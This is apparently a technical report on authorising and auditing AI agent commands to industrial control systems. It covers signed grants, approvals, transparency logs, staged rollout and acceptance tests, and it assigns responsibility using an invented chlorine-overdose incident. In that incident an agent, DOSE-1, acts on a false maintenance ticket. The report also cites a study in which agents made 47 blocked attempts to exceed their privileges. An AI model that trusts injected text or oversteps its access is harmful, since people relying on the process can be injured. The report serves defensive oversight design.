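The enforcement point can save time by verifying the grant, directory and checkpoint when they arrive and storing the results. It then checks only DOSE-1's and Okafor's signatures for each command, which brings the estimate back to 1.87 milliseconds, but it still has to look up the grant's revocation status every time. The estimates also leave out reading the controller's mode and writing the spent approval to permanent storage, which could take as long as the signature checks.

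Das estimates that the final check in a gateway typically takes well under 1 to 5 milliseconds, but Das's version checks a code made with a secret key, which is usually faster than checking a signature. All of these are design figures. No measurement of a complete envelope check appears to have been published, and Sharif's example does not appear to record a real test. Its message has a timestamp from March 2024, but the log entry for the same command is from March 2026, so the example's own 30-second check would have refused the command.

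In a control loop that repeats every 10 milliseconds, a 4.27-millisecond check would use 43 percent of the time, and a 15.77-millisecond check would not fit. Morrison and Whiteside write that if an authority check can stall a time-critical loop, the plant has put the check in the wrong place. A setpoint change is outside the loop and much less urgent. Okafor took eight minutes to decide on 3.0 mg/L, so another 16 milliseconds would make no practical difference.

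Speed matters more during a flood of false requests. One processor can check 1,250 signatures a second at 0.8 milliseconds each, or about 320 at 3.1 milliseconds each. Sharif recommends rate limits and faster hardware against such floods. The limit should apply to each sender separately, because false requests could use up a shared limit and block DOSE-1. The works expects only a few writes a minute from DOSE-1, so it can set a low limit and probably does not need the faster hardware.

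## Reading the record and deciding who was responsible

The enforcement point cannot take back a command once it has gone to the controller. Anyone who later investigates what happened and who was responsible depends on the audit record, the envelope's fifth binding. Morrison and Whiteside require this record in every risk class.

### What the audit record contains

For a request to raise the chlorine setpoint to 3.0 mg/L, the record might contain these invented details.

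| Field | Content | Required by version 02? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | DOSE-1 | Yes |
| Principal | Ana Ruiz | Yes |
| Grant | Digest of Ruiz's grant for October | Yes |
| Approval | Digest of Tom Okafor's approval | Yes, where the command needs one |
| Asset | The chlorine setpoint on the dosing controller | Yes |
| Time | 14:03:00 on 21 October 2026 | Yes |
| Provenance term | How somebody checked the record's claim | Yes |
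| Action and value | Change setpoint to 3.0 mg/L | No |

The missing value does little harm here because Okafor signed a digest that covers it, so an investigator who has his approval can recover the value. But a request for 2.0 mg/L needs no approval, so its record could meet every listed requirement and show that DOSE-1 changed the setpoint without showing the new value. The works should put the action and its value in every record.

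The record does not have to include Okafor's name. Schrock points out that a record with only the digest of an approval keeps the approver's identity private until somebody produces the approval itself. Until then, the approval does not count as evidence. Nobody can reconstruct an approval from its digest, so the works has to store approvals as carefully as it stores the log.

### Signed statements and inclusion receipts

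The record's format is the most settled part of the envelope. It comes from RFC 9943 and RFC 9942, which the IETF published as proposed standards in June 2026. RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes how to log signed claims about products such as software releases, and it allows other uses.

An issuer signs a statement together with its own identifier and the statement's subject. It sends the result to a transparency service, which runs an append-only log. The service verifies the signature, applies its admission rules, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt. The log also contains the admission rules, so an auditor can check which ones applied on a given day.

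The receipt relies on a Merkle tree, a way of combining many digests into one. Suppose the log has eight entries, A to H. The service hashes each entry, then hashes the eight digests in pairs to get four, those four in pairs to get two, and the last two together to get a single digest called the root, which it signs.

To prove that F is in the log, the receipt needs only three other digests: E, the pair GH, and the group ABCD. The checker hashes F, combines the result with E, then with GH, then with ABCD, to compute the root. It then verifies the service's signature on that root. If anyone has altered F, the checker computes a different root and the signature check fails. For a log of a million entries, each receipt needs about 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

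*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (RFC 9942), by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines this format. It advises leaving the root out of the receipt so that a checker cannot accidentally skip calculating it. It also defines a consistency proof, which shows that a newer version of a log still begins with all the entries of an older one. In its example, six digests are enough to compare a log of 20 entries with its later version of 104.

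Birkholz and colleagues compare registration to notarisation. A notary can confirm that Okafor signed a letter without knowing whether the letter is true, and registration likewise proves only that the issuer made the statement. Entries may appear in a different order from the one in which issuers signed them, unless the service guarantees otherwise. An issuer can also choose not to register statements it would prefer to hide.

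Birkholz and colleagues allow an exception to the append-only rule. If someone steals the service's signing key, the service can roll the log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there. The works should keep its own copies of entries and receipts, because a rollback could remove evidence recorded after that point.

### Provenance terms

Each record must also carry a provenance term, a label for how its claim was corroborated. *Substrate-Provenance Annotation Grammar for Large-Language-Model Output* (Morrison, 2026, work in progress) defines the closed list of labels, which was drawn up for text written by language models.

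The list suits software work. Seven of its labels cover a code repository's history, a text search, a file's contents, a file's modification time, a response from an outside data service, a data stream's subscriber count, and the identity of a program on a local connection. The eighth, "unverified-inference", means nothing corroborated the claim. A separate term, "decayed-to-uncertainty", means the claim was checked but the check is now too old.

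No label covers a chlorine analyser or a register in a controller. The works cannot add its own label, because software has to treat any unknown label as "unverified-inference". The works could publish the analyser's readings through a data service and use the data service label, but a reader could not tell from that label that an instrument was involved.

Morrison and Whiteside require the enforcement point to refuse a record that has no term or whose term has decayed to uncertainty. Their rule does not mention "unverified-inference". Taken literally, it makes the enforcement point refuse a command whose supporting reading is an hour too old but accept one with no supporting reading. They also write that a record that does not show how it came to be believed "does not confer authority", so they may want the enforcement point to refuse both. With the current list, though, refusing both would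 block almost every command in a plant.

The label is weak evidence in any case. Morrison acknowledges that it isn't cryptographically tied to an observation and tells readers to treat it as the issuer's claim, which they can test by querying the named source again. That works for a file but not for a chlorine reading, which may have changed for good reasons since. To check the 14:20 reading, an investigator would need the works to have a historian, a database of past readings.

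Morrison suggests asking for three different kinds of source for claims with outside effects. If a future list of source kinds had a single label for instruments, three chlorine sensors would count as one kind. Until Morrison adds suitable labels, the works should state in the text of the record which instrument was used, what it read and when.

### Two entries for one command

The enforcement point must refuse a command if the audit record is missing from its envelope, so the record has to exist before the action. Yet Morrison and Whiteside also require the record to include what the enforcement point observed and whether the outcome is unresolved. At 14:03:00 there is no outcome yet. They also do not specify who signs the record. Its place in the envelope suggests that DOSE-1 or the approval software signs it, but the observations it must include suggest that the enforcement point does.

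Nobody can edit a log entry later, so each command would need two linked entries. The first, registered before the command, would contain the fields in the table. In the second, the enforcement point would record whether it refused or sent the command, and what it then observed.

Related designs already separate the record made before an action from the record made after it. Das commits evidence before issuing permission to write and records more evidence after the output has changed. Schrock's approval is a bundle before the action and a full receipt afterwards. The first log entry can include the bundle's digest but not the receipt's, because the receipt does not exist yet.

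The works could link the entries by giving each command an identifier, using it as the subject of both statements, and quoting the first entry's digest in the second. Birkholz and colleagues expect different issuers to share a subject, and they let an issuer supersede its own earlier statement with a new one on the same subject. If the outcome is unresolved at 14:03 and becomes clear at 14:20, the enforcement point adds a third entry and leaves the second unchanged.

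If a first entry has no second one, the outcome is unknown until somebody looks at the process.

Refused commands need a second entry too. Das's pseudocode records evidence only when it allows a write, so an intruder could try a hundred bad values and leave no protected trace. Das's sample evidence also carries a code made with a secret key. As with the codes in DNP3, anyone able to check it could also have made it. Schrock forbids such codes for evidence that third parties must verify, and third parties must be able to verify an audit record.

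### A log inside the plant

During an outage, DOSE-1 needs a log it can still reach, because a transparency service must register a statement before it releases the receipt that the envelope has to contain. If the only service is on the internet, the enforcement point has to refuse everything DOSE-1 sends.

A stored checkpoint cannot show that a later entry is in the log. For example, a checkpoint from 12:55 fixes the log's root at that time, so it does not cover an entry from 14:03. To check the later entry, the enforcement point needs a newer root signed by the service and a consistency proof from the old root to the new one.

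The plant can get both from a log on its own premises. Birkholz and colleagues allow an issuer to register the same signed statement in several logs, each of which returns its own receipt. During an outage, the enforcement point would accept receipts from the plant's log. When the connection returned, the plant would register the same statements with an outside service.

However, the works would then run the log that might incriminate it. It could show one version of the log to its insurer and another to the regulator. It could also rebuild the log without an embarrassing entry before anyone outside had seen a new root. Signatures limit this somewhat, since the works cannot forge Okafor's approval without his key, but the works could still remove his refusal.

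Schrock's remedy is to have independent witnesses compare each new root with the last one they accepted and then sign it. The witnesses need separate management, keys and equipment, so two servers in the plant's control room would not count. A witness can detect conflicting versions of a log, but not an event that someone left out from the start.

During an outage, a utility cannot reach outside witnesses over the network either. As a simple substitute, staff can write the root as 64 characters and read it over the telephone to a neighbouring utility every two hours. The neighbour cannot check it on the spot, but an investigator can later test whether the log still matches it.

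An outside log can store digests of the works' commands, so it doesn't have to reveal the commands themselves. However, Steele and colleagues note that receipts can disclose the size of a log, so a person with two receipts could calculate how many entries the works made between them. This disclosure seems acceptable for a chlorine setpoint.

### An invented incident on 21 October

At 12:40, a contractor's maintenance ticket wrongly reports a burst water main. The broken pipe belongs to a farm's private supply. At 13:00 a storm cuts the works' outside connection. DOSE-1 reads the ticket and requests 3.0 mg/L at 14:02:10, and Okafor approves the request 40 seconds later. The enforcement point sends the command at 14:03:05, gets no reply and logs the outcome as unresolved. At 14:20 it reads the setpoint back as 3.0, sees that the analyser's reading is rising, and records both in a new entry.

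At 17:30 a dialysis clinic reports that chlorine has got past its filters and three patients are ill. Okafor returns the setpoint to 1.8 within two minutes. The connection comes back at 18:05, and the works copies its log entries to the outside service. The next morning an engineer finds that the control analyser has been reading 20 percent low since 12 October.

| Question | What the cryptography proves | What somebody asserts | What a measurement adds |
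|---|---|---|---|
| Who requested 3.0 mg/L? | DOSE-1's listed key signed the request | The works: the key is in DOSE-1's software | Nothing |
| Who permitted the request? | A key signed a grant that covers it | The works' register: the key is Ana Ruiz's | Nothing |
| Who approved it? | An enrolled key signed this exact action | The approver directory: the key is Tom Okafor's | Nothing |
| When? | The entries existed by 18:05 | The works' log and clock: the approval came at 14:02:50 | The rise in chlorine began soon after 14:03 |
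| Did the setpoint change? | The enforcement point's key signed a statement that it did | The enforcement point: it read back 3.0 | Chlorine rose, so something raised the dose |
| How much chlorine left the site? | Nothing | The control analyser's log: 3.0 mg/L | The shut-off system's own sensor read 3.75 mg/L |

The investigator also has to check that the records concern the same command. Schrock (2026) warns in *Authorization Evidence Chains*, a work in progress, that each piece of evidence can be valid under its own rules while referring to a different action. Suppose Okafor had approved 2.4 mg/L that morning. If someone filed that approval with the afternoon's command, every signature would verify, and the investigator would find the mistake only by comparing the action digests.

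The times in the log are less certain than they look. The outside service can prove that the entries existed by 18:05. By then, the works had known about the patients for 35 minutes and still controlled the only copy of the log. If somebody had read the root over the telephone at 15:00, the investigator could have shown that the approval was in the log well before anyone knew of the harm.

The same problem arises if Okafor says that someone stole his security key. A thief can sign today and enter yesterday's time. Schrock therefore requires independent evidence of order, such as an earlier log checkpoint, before a checker accepts that a signature predates a theft. The entry at 18:05 would prove that this signature was not made that night, but not that Okafor had the key at 14:02.

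### Why the analyser confirmed the wrong dose

The enforcement point observed the process, as Morrison and Whiteside ask, and the analyser's reading matched the command. But an instrument inside a control loop will appear to confirm almost any setpoint, however wrong the instrument is, because the controller adjusts the process until the reading equals the setpoint. Here, if the analyser reads 20 percent low, the controller keeps the pump adding chlorine until the reading is 3.0 mg/L, when the water contains 3.0 ÷ 0.8 = 3.75 mg/L.

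Reading the register back is weaker still, since it uses the same network path as the command and shows only what the controller has stored. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a light in the control room went out when the control system commanded the valve to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

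An independent read-back needs a sensor that the controller does not use. The works already had one in its shut-off system. From 12 October that sensor read 2.25 mg/L while the control analyser read 1.8. Its reading of 3.75 on the 21st was below the shut-off limit of 4.0, so the valve correctly stayed open. Nobody had set up an alarm for a difference between the two instruments. Such an alarm can read the shut-off sensor's output without being able to affect the shut-off.

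The chlorine store is another check. If the works treats 100 cubic metres of water an hour, a dose of 1.8 mg/L uses 180 grams of chlorine an hour and a dose of 2.25 mg/L uses 225 grams. Over nine days, those doses use 38.9 and 48.6 kilograms, leaving aside chlorine that reacts before it reaches the sensors. Almost ten kilograms more than expected had left the tank before DOSE-1 made its request.

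### Attribution is not yet responsibility

The investigator can now tell that DOSE-1 requested the command under Ruiz's grant and that Okafor's key approved it. *Agent Principal Binding* separates three claims: who authorised a task, which agent is acting, and what evidence somebody can later verify. Attributing the command does not settle who is to blame. Since Aristotle, philosophers have generally held that a person is to blame for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. In a control room, control requires enough time to decide and a real power to refuse.

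Matthias (2004) argues in *The Responsibility Gap* that machines that learn can leave nobody who meets these conditions. The maker or user of an ordinary machine answers for it because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine changes its own rules through experience, neither its maker nor its user can predict it well enough to deserve the blame. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. Even if DOSE-1 does not learn after delivery, its supplier cannot predict its response to every possible ticket, so the argument still applies.

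Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people decide whether to release a machine and can decide who will answer for it. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that people hold each other responsible in several ways, and can, for example, demand an explanation or a repair even from someone who did not foresee the harm.

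For the events of 21 October, the replies to Matthias's argument seem stronger than the argument itself. Nobody could have predicted that DOSE-1 would act on this ticket, but both its supplier and Ruiz could have foreseen that a language model might treat a false ticket as true, and that is enough to expect precautions from them. Matthias's argument is stronger when the kind of failure is new and everyone has taken reasonable care. In that case, perhaps nobody is to blame, although the works could still owe the patients compensation.

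*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates four problems that Matthias treats together. They concern blame for harm, people's ability to explain their conduct to each other, public bodies' ability to account for themselves to citizens, and people's awareness of their duties before anything goes wrong. The envelope probably helps most with the last two, because the town can find out under whose authority DOSE-1 acted, and Ruiz had to think about her duties when she signed. It helps much less with deciding who was at fault.

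The envelope must name a principal, so every change DOSE-1 makes comes with a human name. A hurried reader could take that name as proof that somebody was in control, even if nobody was.

### Okafor as a moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. The operator may have had little control over what happened. Her cases include Three Mile Island, where early accounts stressed operator error, and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew had to fly by hand at an altitude where they seldom did so.

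Okafor is in a similar position. The log records his decision, timed to the second, but has no entry for the manager who postponed the analyser's calibration or for the decision to have one supervisor handle every request during a storm. Someone who reads only the envelope would see his approval as the only human act that afternoon.

The log can also help Okafor if the investigator looks beyond the one command. Suppose it contains nine requests for his approval between 13:55 and 14:02, from DOSE-1 and other agents. To keep up, he had less than a minute on average for each, fatigue aside. The works should also keep a copy of what his screen displayed, so that he can show it did not include the second sensor's reading.

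Elish's idea can excuse too much if applied to every operator. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and federal investigators criticised both her inattention and the company's safety practices. An organisation can put someone in an unfair position, and that person can still fail at something they were able to do. The works' procedure required Okafor to telephone the clinic before approving more than 2.2 mg/L, and he did not.

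### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, look for control in the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules, and set two conditions for it. Under "tracking", the arrangement must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Under "tracing", an outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for the outcome.

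The works fails the first condition. The strongest reason against 3.0 mg/L was the danger to dialysis patients, but that danger could affect the dose only if a busy supervisor remembered to make a telephone call. If the enforcement point had required confirmation from the clinic, the danger would have affected the dose even if the supervisor had forgotten to call. Okafor's signature involved a human in the decision but did not ensure this.

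Whether the works meets the second condition depends on what Ruiz understood. If the supplier's manual warned that DOSE-1 treats maintenance tickets as true, and she read it before signing the grant, the outcome traces back to her, though not only to her. If the supplier did not disclose this, she accepted responsibility for a system she had no fair chance to understand.

Unlike version 02, this account does not treat a human decision at the last moment as essential. A narrow band, checked against two sensors, might be under better human control than a command that a tired person signed in 40 seconds. Morrison and Whiteside could answer that a signature is at least easy to verify, while no test can confirm tracking.

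That answer has some force. Both conditions come in degrees, and the original account does not settle whose reasons should take priority when they conflict. In *Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) later ordered reasons by how close they are to the action, from a driver's immediate intention to society's wish for safe roads. This makes conflicts easier to describe. At the works, the closer reason was to disinfect a pipe and the more distant one was to keep harmful water from patients, but someone still has to decide that protecting patients takes priority.

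### Who could have refused?

The three tests from the control room give different results for the four parties.

| | Knowledge | Time | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | Knew that DOSE-1 trusted tickets, but not about this request | Days before signing the grant, none at 14:02 | Could have set a lower limit or required two approvers |
| Tom Okafor | Saw the value and the ticket, but not the second sensor | Less than two minutes per request | Could have refused this command |
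| The employer | Had both sensors' readings for nine days | Months to plan staffing and maintenance | Could have calibrated the analyser, added an alarm or kept DOSE-1 away from tickets |
| The agent's supplier | Knew that language models can believe false text | The whole of development | Could have made DOSE-1 seek a second source, but had no say on the day |

On these facts the employer bears the most responsibility. Comparing two chlorine sensors is ordinary maintenance, and the employer had the time and money to arrange it. It also chose how many approvals one supervisor would face. This holds even if no single employee noticed the two sensor readings, which could be recorded in a database without anyone knowing about them.

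Okafor has a smaller share of the responsibility, because he skipped a call he knew he should make. The nine requests are a partial excuse, and his share would be much larger if there had been only one request and a quiet control room. Ruiz should explain why her grant allowed values up to 3.5 mg/L with a single approval, though she had no part in the decision that afternoon. The supplier deserves some credit for the warning in its manual, but that is a poor substitute for a product that checks whether a main has really burst.

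Other people could reasonably divide the blame differently. They would need facts that no envelope contains, such as the maintenance budget, the staff rota, the supplier's manual and Okafor's training record. The works should keep these records as carefully as it keeps the envelopes, whether or not the law requires it.

### Coercion, collusion and a harmful first command

If the chief executive had told Okafor to sign or lose his job, Okafor's signature would have been the same. Schrock stresses that receipts make coercion attributable, but here they would attribute the decision to Okafor, who was the victim. The works needs a way for staff to report pressure to someone outside their line of management, and an investigator should interview approvers before drawing conclusions from their signatures.

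Collusion is equally hard to detect. If a dishonest engineer and a dishonest supervisor agree to approve a harmful dose, the log will contain valid approvals from two different people, as the policy requires. A pattern such as two people always signing within seconds of each other can raise suspicion, but they may just sit at neighbouring desks.

A harmful first command within the grant's scope is the hardest case, because it can comply with every rule. DOSE-1 could have requested 2.2 mg/L without approval, and with the faulty analyser the water would have contained 2.75 mg/L. The command's record would look like that of any other valid change, so an investigator could not tell from it whether an intruder controlled DOSE-1, a false ticket misled it, or it made an ordinary error.

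If the record includes DOSE-1's own explanation for the request, Morrison and Whiteside require it to carry a separate provenance term, and the explanation remains an unverified claim. Keeping everything DOSE-1 read before the request, along with the exact version of its model, is more useful because an investigator can then run the model again many times, with and without the ticket. If it requests more chlorine in 19 of 20 runs with the ticket and in none without it, the ticket very probably caused the original request. The investigator would still have to find out whether the person who wrote the ticket was careless or meant to cause harm.

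## Introducing the envelope in a plant and testing it

A trial of a few weeks might have exposed the faulty analyser and the flood of approval requests that led to the invented accident of 21 October. The works should therefore introduce the envelope in stages, starting with one asset and one kind of command.

### Choosing the first command

Morrison and Whiteside suggest starting with one class of assets or one high-consequence verb and extending from there, but they set no stages or time limits. The enforcement point is added at the conduit, so the plant can keep its controller, safety system and historian.

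The works could start with the chlorine setpoint and the verb "change setpoint". This covers the dangerous request for 3.0 mg/L as well as routine changes between 1.5 and 2.2 mg/L, which are frequent enough for a trial. To be 95 percent confident that the enforcement point wrongly refuses fewer than 1 in 100 genuine commands, the works would need about 300 genuine commands in a row without a false refusal, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. At 24 setpoint changes a day, that takes 13 days. If requests above 2.2 mg/L come twice a month, 300 of them would take more than 12 years, so the works has to rehearse those.

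DOSE-1 should have no other write access during the trial. If it could also stop the dosing pump, the works would be checking its setpoint changes but not this more dangerous command.

### Observe, warn, enforce, extend

Das would run the pilot on a single interface that carries writes from a new assistant or one manufacturer's gateway. The new check runs beside the existing command log, and the operators' screens keep their existing controls. The plant counts the writes the check would have stopped, measures the added delay, and then expands zone by zone.

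Sharif's plan starts much wider, with gateways that log all unsigned traffic, then warn about it, then block it, and finally require higher trust levels. Each phase lasts at least 30 days, so the plant blocks nothing for the first 60 days. Logging everything can uncover agents that nobody knew about, which Das's narrow pilot could miss. But blocking all unsigned traffic at once is risky, since a forgotten reporting tool or a pump vendor's connection would stop working the same day. The works can combine the two plans by logging all traffic to the dosing controller while enforcing the envelope only on DOSE-1's setpoint changes.

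Schrock defines the modes more exactly. In observe mode, the enforcement point lets every command through and records the decision it would have enforced. In warn mode, it reports its real decision, but the sender may still proceed. Schrock forbids the enforcement point from claiming to have enforced anything in either mode. A plant at these stages doesn't conform to version 02, which requires refusal.

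Observe mode adds no danger if an agent already writes to the plant, because its commands would have gone through anyway. DOSE-1 is new, however, so observe mode would give it write access without blocking any of its commands. The works should instead have the enforcement point check DOSE-1's requests and then discard them, while Okafor makes any change himself.

| Stage | What happens to DOSE-1's request | What to measure | When to move on |
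|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | The enforcement point checks it, records a decision and discards it | Would-be refusals by reason, added delay, differences between the two chlorine sensors | 300 genuine requests have passed in a row, and someone has explained every earlier refusal |
| Warn | Okafor sees the decision, signs where necessary and still makes the change himself | Prompts per shift, time to sign, refusals, changes made despite a warning | Approvals stay near five a shift, and approvers catch the deliberately wrong requests |
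| Enforce | The enforcement point sends or refuses it | False refusals, unresolved outcomes, time for a revocation to take effect, hours on manual control | Three months have passed without an unexplained outcome |
| Extend | The same, for one more verb or asset | The same, after repeating the acceptance tests | Each extension goes through all the stages |

The warn stage should be short. Okafor will soon notice that nothing depends on his signature, and he may start signing without reading and keep doing so in the next stage.

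Approvals from the trial are also a hazard because their signatures are genuine. If the works starts enforcing at noon, an approval that Okafor signed in a rehearsal at 11:55 could still be valid until 12:10. Trial approvals should name a different audience so that the live enforcement point rejects them.

If enforcement goes badly, the works should return to manual dosing, because Schrock's observe mode would let every command through. Okafor therefore has to stay able to dose by hand, and CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI can lose such skills. The works could run one shift a month without DOSE-1 and record how long operators take to correct a deviation.

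The works should also rehearse cutting off DOSE-1. Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that in October 2026 three US agencies listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue AI agents. A useful measure in the rehearsal is the time between the chief executive's decision to revoke the grant and the first refused command.

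### Denying agents write access: the Azure study

A plant can avoid much of this work by never letting agents write to equipment. In *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft describe eight months under such a rule. Their system controls what agents may do in a cloud network that spans hundreds of data centres.

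Each request from an agent carries a token from the human who delegated the task, the agent's own identity, and the context, such as the incident that prompted the work. The agent gets only the access that all three allow. The request must then pass five layers of checks, any of which can block it. They determine whether the agent may use the platform, the tool, the particular function and the particular values, and whether circumstances permit the action. For example, a rule might allow a function only during an active incident and on at most ten devices.

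Agents may read from network devices through a proxy but may not contact them directly. They may write to telemetry and corporate systems but not to devices or the core platform. An agent that finds a fix passes it to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested. Playbooks can hold limited write permissions. An agent cannot start the approval process for the riskiest writes, which need approval from several people.

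The system that Malik and colleagues describe covered more than 20 agents, more than 60 playbooks and 123 human users. They report 1,474 playbook runs, no unauthorised writes, and 47 detected attempts by agents to exceed their privileges, all blocked. The system wrongly refused 0.3 percent of legitimate operations. A check took 3.2 milliseconds on average, but the slowest 1 percent took more than 8.1 milliseconds and would exceed Sharif's limit of 5 milliseconds. The plant should therefore measure its slowest checks as well as the average.

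They plot denial rates for each layer but don't give the numbers. The rates fell over the eight months, and most denials came from the layer that checks values. In those cases the agent was using a permitted tool and function with a value that wasn't permitted. At the works, this would be DOSE-1 changing the right setpoint to the wrong number, which is another reason to write the range into the grant.

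The security results are weaker than they sound. Agents had no permission to write to devices, so a count of zero unauthorised writes is close to what the design should guarantee. The 47 attempts are only those the system detected. Even if they were a fair sample, 47 successes in a row would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The study had no comparison group, and the people who built the system also evaluated it. The workload is also unclear. The abstract mentions thousands of operations a day, but the results give 450 a day for agents, and 1,474 playbook runs over eight months would be only about six a day.

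Still, the study is decent evidence that agents can do useful work without writing to equipment themselves. Keeping agents to suggestions is a sensible starting point for a plant, and it fits the official preference for designs that push data out of the control network. If DOSE-1 suggested eight changes a shift and Okafor typed in the ones he agreed with, the works would have a named person behind each change with little extra work. But at higher volumes, such as ten suggestions a minute, Okafor would either ignore them or copy them without thinking. If he copied them, the log would list decisions under his name that he had not really made.

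Playbooks leave the question of authority open, because the agent still influences which one runs. Suppose an engineer at the works has written and tested a playbook that raises chlorine to 3.0 mg/L for six hours. A false maintenance ticket could lead DOSE-1 to request it, and the dialysis patients would be in the same danger. Under Version 02, a request that "commands the change of" a physical process is a control action, so the request to run the playbook would probably still need an envelope. Playbooks help by reducing DOSE-1's choices from any value between 1.0 and 3.5 mg/L to a few tested doses.

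Malik and colleagues also concede that the delegating human needs an active session, which makes work outside office hours difficult and would be a problem for DOSE-1 at night.

### Eleven acceptance tests

Before enforcing anything, the works should try to make the system fail. All the tests below except the safety trip test use a spare controller with a simulated pump. The tester reads the register with a separate tool, because software can report a refusal after it has written the value.

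| Input | Expected result | What a wrong result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| DOSE-1 requests 3.0 mg/L with a valid grant and Okafor's approval | The setpoint becomes 3.0 and the record names everyone involved | The system refuses genuine commands |
| Okafor approves 3.0, but the command contains 3.5 | Refused: action changed | The software compares only the asset and the verb |
| After a power cut, someone puts a used approval into a new envelope | Refused: already spent | The list of used approvals is only in memory, or it identifies the envelope instead of the approval |
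| The chief executive revokes the grant, and DOSE-1 requests 2.0 after the declared delay | Refused: revoked | Revocations do not arrive, or nobody checks them |
| DOSE-1 approves its own request with a key that the tester has added to the approver directory | Refused: the initiator cannot approve | The software accepts any listed key without comparing the approver with the initiator |
| A flawless approval arrives under an issuer's key that the works never chose to trust | Refused: unknown issuer | The software treats a valid signature as sufficient |
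| FLOW-2 presents the grant that Ruiz signed for DOSE-1 | Refused: wrong agent | The grant works for whoever holds it |
| A program on DOSE-1's server writes directly to the controller | No connection | The gateway is not the only route |
| The tester blocks the controller's reply to an approved command | Reported as unresolved, with no second write | The software guesses the outcome, or automatic retries are still on |
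| The tester cuts the outside connection until the revocation list is too old | DOSE-1's requests succeed before the age limit and fail after it; Okafor's own commands work throughout | The software ignores the list's age, depends on an outside service, or blocks the operator too |
| With every identity service off, the tester simulates 4.1 mg/L at the shut-off sensor | The valve closes as quickly as usual | Something in the safety path depends on an identity check |

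The test with a genuine command is needed because a system that refused every command would pass most of the other tests. The swapped value is 3.5 because Ruiz's grant allows up to 3.5 with approval. A value of 9.0 would fail the range check and leave the digest comparison untested.

A single randomly timed power cut could easily miss the risky moment between recording an approval as spent and sending the command. If that gap lasts 5 of the 50 milliseconds in which the enforcement point handles a command, a randomly timed cut within those 50 milliseconds has a 10 percent chance of hitting it. The tester would need 44 such cuts for a 99 percent chance of hitting it at least once. It is easier to have the vendor add a test setting that pauses the software in the gap, so the tester can cut the power then.

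The self-approval test also checks a point on which the drafts differ. Version 02 says the approver of a consequential action "SHOULD NOT" be the agent that initiated it, which allows exceptions. Schrock forbids self-approval outright, so the works should put the stricter rule in its purchase contract.

To test what happens when the network is severed, the plant can shorten the age limit from 24 hours to one hour. Moving the clock forward would be quicker, but it would also make approvals and grants expire, so the tester could not tell which check had refused the command.

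The people responsible for the safety system should run the trip test on the real valve during a planned stop. They should switch off the enforcement point, the log, the approver directory and the name servers together, because a fallback from one to another could hide a dependence. They should time the valve with all four off and again with all four on. If the two times differ by more than the valve's normal variation, the plant should not go ahead with the envelope, even if the other tests went well.

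### How far existing software has been tested

Schrock's team produced most of the working software for parts of the envelope. The table shows the status at the end of August 2026.

| Software | Who wrote it | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt checkers in JavaScript, Python and Go | Schrock's team | All three agree on 193 cases |
| Receipt checker in Rust | An outside developer | Passed 164 cases on 11 July 2026 |
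| Checker for the approval bundle | Schrock's team | 27 generated cases |
| Complete envelope check at an enforcement point | Nobody yet | None |

The agreement between the three languages helps find programming errors, but it is weaker evidence that the specification is clear, because a team that misreads its own text is likely to misread it the same way each time. Schrock acknowledges this and calls the result a consistency check.

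The Rust program is better evidence, but it passed only an earlier, smaller set of cases. Morrison and Whiteside call those cases a "clean-room subset", which suggests that the developer worked from the specification without seeing the original code. Schrock is more cautious, because the developer's statement about how the program was written predates the version that passed the tests.

The approval bundle matters most to a plant because the enforcement point would check it before sending a command. It is also the least tested, with only one checker and no outside implementation. The 27 test cases include useful attacks, such as substituting a different action or combining signatures from separate approval attempts, but they do not show that a gateway would record the approval as used before a power cut.

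Schrock's project has also tested the protocol with formal models, which are simplified mathematical descriptions that a computer can search for flaws. Ten properties held in one model, including that an initiator cannot approve its own action. When the modellers removed the single-use rule, the computer found a way to replay an approval, so the rule is necessary in that model to prevent replay. The model assumes perfect signatures and does not cover clocks, programming errors, or whether a physical effect happens only once.

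None of these tests involved a plant, and neither Das nor Sharif reports a trial in one. Morrison and Whiteside ask for an independent implementation that checks envelopes for one real control protocol. The works could provide such a test, but version 02 does not specify the message format, so the works' first system would probably depend on a single vendor. The contract should therefore require the vendor to publish its format and hand over the test results.

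### Duties under security standards and official guidance

Each binding corresponds to something that security rules already ask for, though none of them covers a whole duty.

| Binding | Existing duty that it could support | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | IEC 62443: identify and authenticate software and devices | Cover all the other software and devices |
| Principal reference | NERC CIP-007: know which people may use a shared account | Keep the list for accounts that no agent uses |
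| Authorisation grant | IEC 62443: use control, meaning that the system enforces permissions. NERC CIP-004: authorise access, and remove it promptly when someone leaves | Close the person's own logins and site access |
| Binding moment | IEC 62443: dual approval for actions with serious consequences | Add a second human where the rule means two people |
| Audit record | IEC 62443: record auditable events. NERC CIP-007: log security events | Log sign-ins, malware alerts and people's own commands |

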